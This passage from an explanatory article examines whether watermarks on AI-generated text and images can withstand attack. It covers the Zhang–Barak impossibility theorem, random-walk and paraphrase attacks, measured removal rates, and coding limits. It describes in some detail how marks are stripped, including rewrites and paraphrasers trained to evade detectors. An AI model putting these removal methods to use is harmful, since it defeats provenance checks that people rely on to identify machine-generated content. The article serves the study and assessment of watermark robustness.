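For pictures, a diffusion model repainted a small random square at each step, for 100 accepted steps. The p-value for Stable Signature rose from 0.000006 to 0.059, and for Stable Diffusion's default wavelet mark from 0.00002 to 0.21. For the wavelet mark, a score of how well the picture matches its prompt hardly changed (35.6 before, 35.5 after). If each square covered 2% of the picture, as the description suggests, only about 13% of the area would not have been repainted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds and the shapes of objects changed. They attacked only pixel-level marks, which ordinary regeneration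 also removes, so the experiment gives little new evidence about marks in the initial noise.

### Good answers with a different meaning

Under the theorem, an attack on a marked picture succeeds if the new picture fits the prompt equally well, even if the walk has replaced a dog on a beach with a different dog on a different beach. Zhang and colleagues chose this standard deliberately because, in their view, a student with a marked essay doesn't need a paraphrase of it, only another essay that would get the same grade. Barak's (2023) talk on the result, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, also starts from a student with an assignment.

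The sample texts show how much an attack can change the meaning. In an answer about why Tesla is worth so much money, the attack replaced one of the reasons, strong financial results, with a strong brand. Either version would satisfy someone who was just curious, but an analyst who needed the point about financial results would have lost it. In an essay about whether beginners contribute more than experts, the attack turned the claim under discussion into a supposed popular saying, "the beginner is king".

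The proof no longer works if the attacker has to keep the meaning of the marked text. The end of the walk is independent of the key only because the set of good answers depends on the prompt alone. The set of texts with the same meaning as the marked text depends on that text, and therefore on the key used to generate it. A walk within this set can still remove a mark in the wording, because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. But if the key was used to choose the meaning itself, every text in the set may carry the mark, and the attacker has to change the meaning to remove it.

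The theorem thus does not rule out a mark that people can remove only by changing what a text says. However, the detector for such a mark would wrongly flag a person who happened to write the same thing independently. Sentence-level marks come closest to this design, though in practice they still depend partly on the wording.

The stricter standard that Diaa and colleagues applied to sentence marks, which requires keeping the content, is right for a client memo, a translation or a picture of a particular politician. The theorem's standard is more realistic for a spammer who needs 1,000 plausible product reviews and doesn't care what each one says.

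### Attackers with a capable model of their own

The theorem is interesting mainly because the attacker can be weaker than the provider's model. Somebody with an equally good unmarked model can generate a fresh answer instead of removing the mark. *Look It Up* (2026), which proposes a mark for short texts such as reviews and social media posts, excludes heavy paraphrasing from its tests because an attacker who can rewrite a text that thoroughly can often produce an unmarked one directly.

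Capable open-weight models, which anyone can run without marking the output, make the theorem's assumptions easier to meet, because the same model can propose changes and judge them. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, expected the assumptions to become more realistic as AI systems improve. But open models also make the attack unnecessary for ordinary requests, such as a school essay or a product review, because they can write these directly.

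The remaining cases are those in which the attacker wants something their own model can't supply. One is an answer too difficult for that model to have written. The weaker model then has to edit the text, and it may fail to detect changes that break a chain of reasoning. Automatic tests can check edits to computer programs, but predictable code can hold little of a mark. The other case is content that is valuable because it is a particular item, such as a picture that has already circulated, and the theorem's notion of quality doesn't fit it. Binding a mark to valuable content is most useful in these two cases, so the theorem is a weaker argument against binding than against marks in general.

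### Slow walks and unreliable judges

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested whether, in practice, walks become independent of the text they start from and judges prevent a loss of quality. They used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and three marks: the red-green mark; SIR, a variant that derives its preferred words from the meaning of the preceding text; and Adaptive, which marks only words where the model has a lot of choice. The prompts asked for essays, news articles and stories, some in general terms and some in detail. The seven kinds of edit ranged from changing single words, for up to 1,000 steps, to paraphrasing the whole text, for up to 100 steps.

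The mixing time depends on a table with a row and a column for every possible text, which is far too large to compute. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore took two answers to the same prompt, ran a walk from one of them, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the result no longer depended on the starting answer, the model could have done no better than guess. Llama identified the right answer in 98.8% of 4,555 tests. GPT-4o resolved 49 of the 53 failures, and a newer reasoning model resolved the last four. Retesting only the failures makes a perfect total easier to reach, but Llama's 98.8% is already far above the 50% expected from guessing.

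This result shows that the walks didn't mix, but a text can lose its mark while its origin remains traceable. A story can keep its plot and its characters' names after every word that held the mark has changed. In the study, sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing left the origin recognisable in all 720 tests but removed 75% of the SIR marks. Slow mixing is more helpful to providers that store their outputs and search for matches, as Krishna and colleagues proposed, although they would have to find the original among millions of texts instead of two.

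To test the judges, Harel-Canada and colleagues collected 795 human verdicts on whether an edited text was at least as good as the original. The best judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. The attacks used a cheaper reward model with an F1 score of 69.8%. People considered the text degraded in about a third of the cases this model approved, and such errors can build up over a walk of 150 steps.

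The attacks removed the mark in 26.1% of cases, using a threshold that flags about 2.3% of unmarked texts. Ten volunteers then compared attacked texts with their originals, and by their judgments 10.5% of attempts both removed the mark and preserved quality. Both figures are averages over 21 combinations of mark and edit, many of which hardly worked. An attacker would choose the most effective edit, so the table shows the one that did best against each mark after human review.

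| Mark | Best edit | Mark removed | Mark removed and quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | Refilling gaps of six tokens | 32% | 23% |
| SIR | Paraphrasing one sentence at a time | 75% | 49% |
| Adaptive | Paraphrasing the whole text | 45% | 18% |
| Average of all 21 combinations | – | 26.1% | 10.5% |

The volunteers read at most 20 texts per combination, so the figures in the last column are uncertain by many percentage points. They could choose the original, the attacked version or a tie. Some readers will prefer the original even if the two texts are equally good, and the study counts each such vote as damage, so the true success rates are probably somewhat higher. Single-word edits did damage the texts. They removed 58% of the SIR marks, but the volunteers accepted only one of the 20 attacked texts they read.

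Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small steps can connect all the good answers. Their example is turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* while every version along the way remains a good story. Good answers may instead form separate islands, in which case the walk never leaves the one it started on. This is a serious objection to the proof, but an attacker doesn't need to reach another island if the first one contains unmarked texts. If the mark is in the choice of words, the first island almost certainly contains some, because a story has many good wordings.

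All the judges were models from 2024 or, at the latest, early 2025, and the best of them were too expensive to use in the long attacks. Harel-Canada and colleagues expect that cheap reasoning models could make such attacks viable. The attacks' low success rates are evidence about the tools of that period, and the researchers would have to repeat the human review with current models to show that the barrier still exists.

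### One good rewrite instead of many small edits

Later tests suggest that attackers of text marks don't need a walk. Li and colleagues tested a very similar attack, a search that knows the prompt, proposes rewrites and keeps those that pass a quality check. On news-style texts, across 18 combinations of six word-level marks and three models, the search removed 59% to 93% of the detected marks, but only 23% to 50% of all texts both lost the mark and satisfied an automatic judge. On average, 36% of texts met both conditions after the search, compared with 69% after a single request to rewrite the whole text.

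A full rewrite avoids both problems that Harel-Canada and colleagues found. It replaces most words at once, so slow mixing doesn't matter, and it takes only one step, so the judge's mistakes can't accumulate. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the SynthID mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. The detector wasn't especially strict, since it also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased texts that had never carried a mark.

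Attackers can also train a model to remove marks. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) summarises 2025 work by Diaa and others, who marked texts with their own key and trained open-weight paraphrasers to prefer rewrites that escaped detection. The paraphrasers evaded every mark tested with negligible loss of quality and without querying the provider's detector. They also worked against marks not used in training.

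None of these attacks comes with a proof, but for word-level marks they are stronger practical evidence than the theorem, because they take few resources and largely keep the meaning. There is less evidence for marks in the choice of sentences, because the walks by Zhang and colleagues and by Harel-Canada and colleagues, and the tests by Li and colleagues, all targeted word-level marks.

### A limit that needs no judge

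The theorem doesn't say how much an attacker has to change before the mark disappears. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, three of whom also worked on the 2023 theorem, derive such a number without assuming any oracles. They treat a marked output as a string of symbols, each of which can take q values. Suppose an attacker replaces every symbol with a random one. By chance, one in q stays the same, so the attacker changes a share of

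1 − 1/q

of the symbols on average. The result is a random string that contains no information about the original. A detector that still flagged it would have to flag random strings in general, and its false positives would be unacceptable. No mark can therefore withstand independent random changes beyond this share. Francati and colleagues also construct codes that withstand any smaller share, so the limit is exact.

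For a string of bits, the limit is one half. For text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is 99.998%, which is hardly a constraint. A red-green detector sorts words into only two lists, but an attacker who doesn't know the lists still has to redraw practically every word to make the pattern random. In pictures, the damage can be much harder to see. Francati and colleagues cropped and resized pictures marked with the pseudorandom code of Gunn and colleagues. This flipped about half of the signs in the estimated noise, so the decoder could no longer recover the code, but the pictures looked intact.

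Cropping moves the picture relative to the grid on which the detector expects the pattern, but it doesn't really randomise the signs, so a detector that tried different positions and scales might find the mark again. The crop exposes a weakness in how one scheme reads its mark, and other schemes could probably avoid it. Lee and Cho's HSQR, for example, survived heavy cropping.

### Promises that a mark can keep

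Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak marks, such as keeping AI-generated text out of training data and making cheating less convenient. Delbianco and colleagues likewise stress that the theorem doesn't make existing marks useless. The theorem means that a provider can't promise its mark will survive every attack that preserves quality, so the provider should state which changes the mark survives and how often.

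Some schemes build this limit into their guarantees. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) requires the detector to find the mark only in texts that are close to a marked one, as defined by a given rule. If the rule counts changed words, an attacker can paraphrase the text so that the guarantee no longer applies. A rule based on meaning would protect much more of the text's value, but the detector would have to measure meaning reliably.

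Anthropic's promise that Claude's mark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite is also weak. It contradicts both of the popular complaints that *Watermarks Without Verification* collected after the announcement, that the mark is easy to remove and that nobody can escape it. Nobody outside the company can check where light editing ends, but the survival formula gives a rough idea. If each check depends on five words and the editor replaces words at random, a 200-word text with an initial z-score of 4.2 falls to the 1% threshold once about 11% of its words have changed. An 800-word text with the same density of marks starts at 8.5 and tolerates about 22%. Counting only the words the editor left alone overstates the tolerable share of edits, almost twofold in a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, because the detector can't distinguish disturbed checks from intact ones and has to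 average over all of them.
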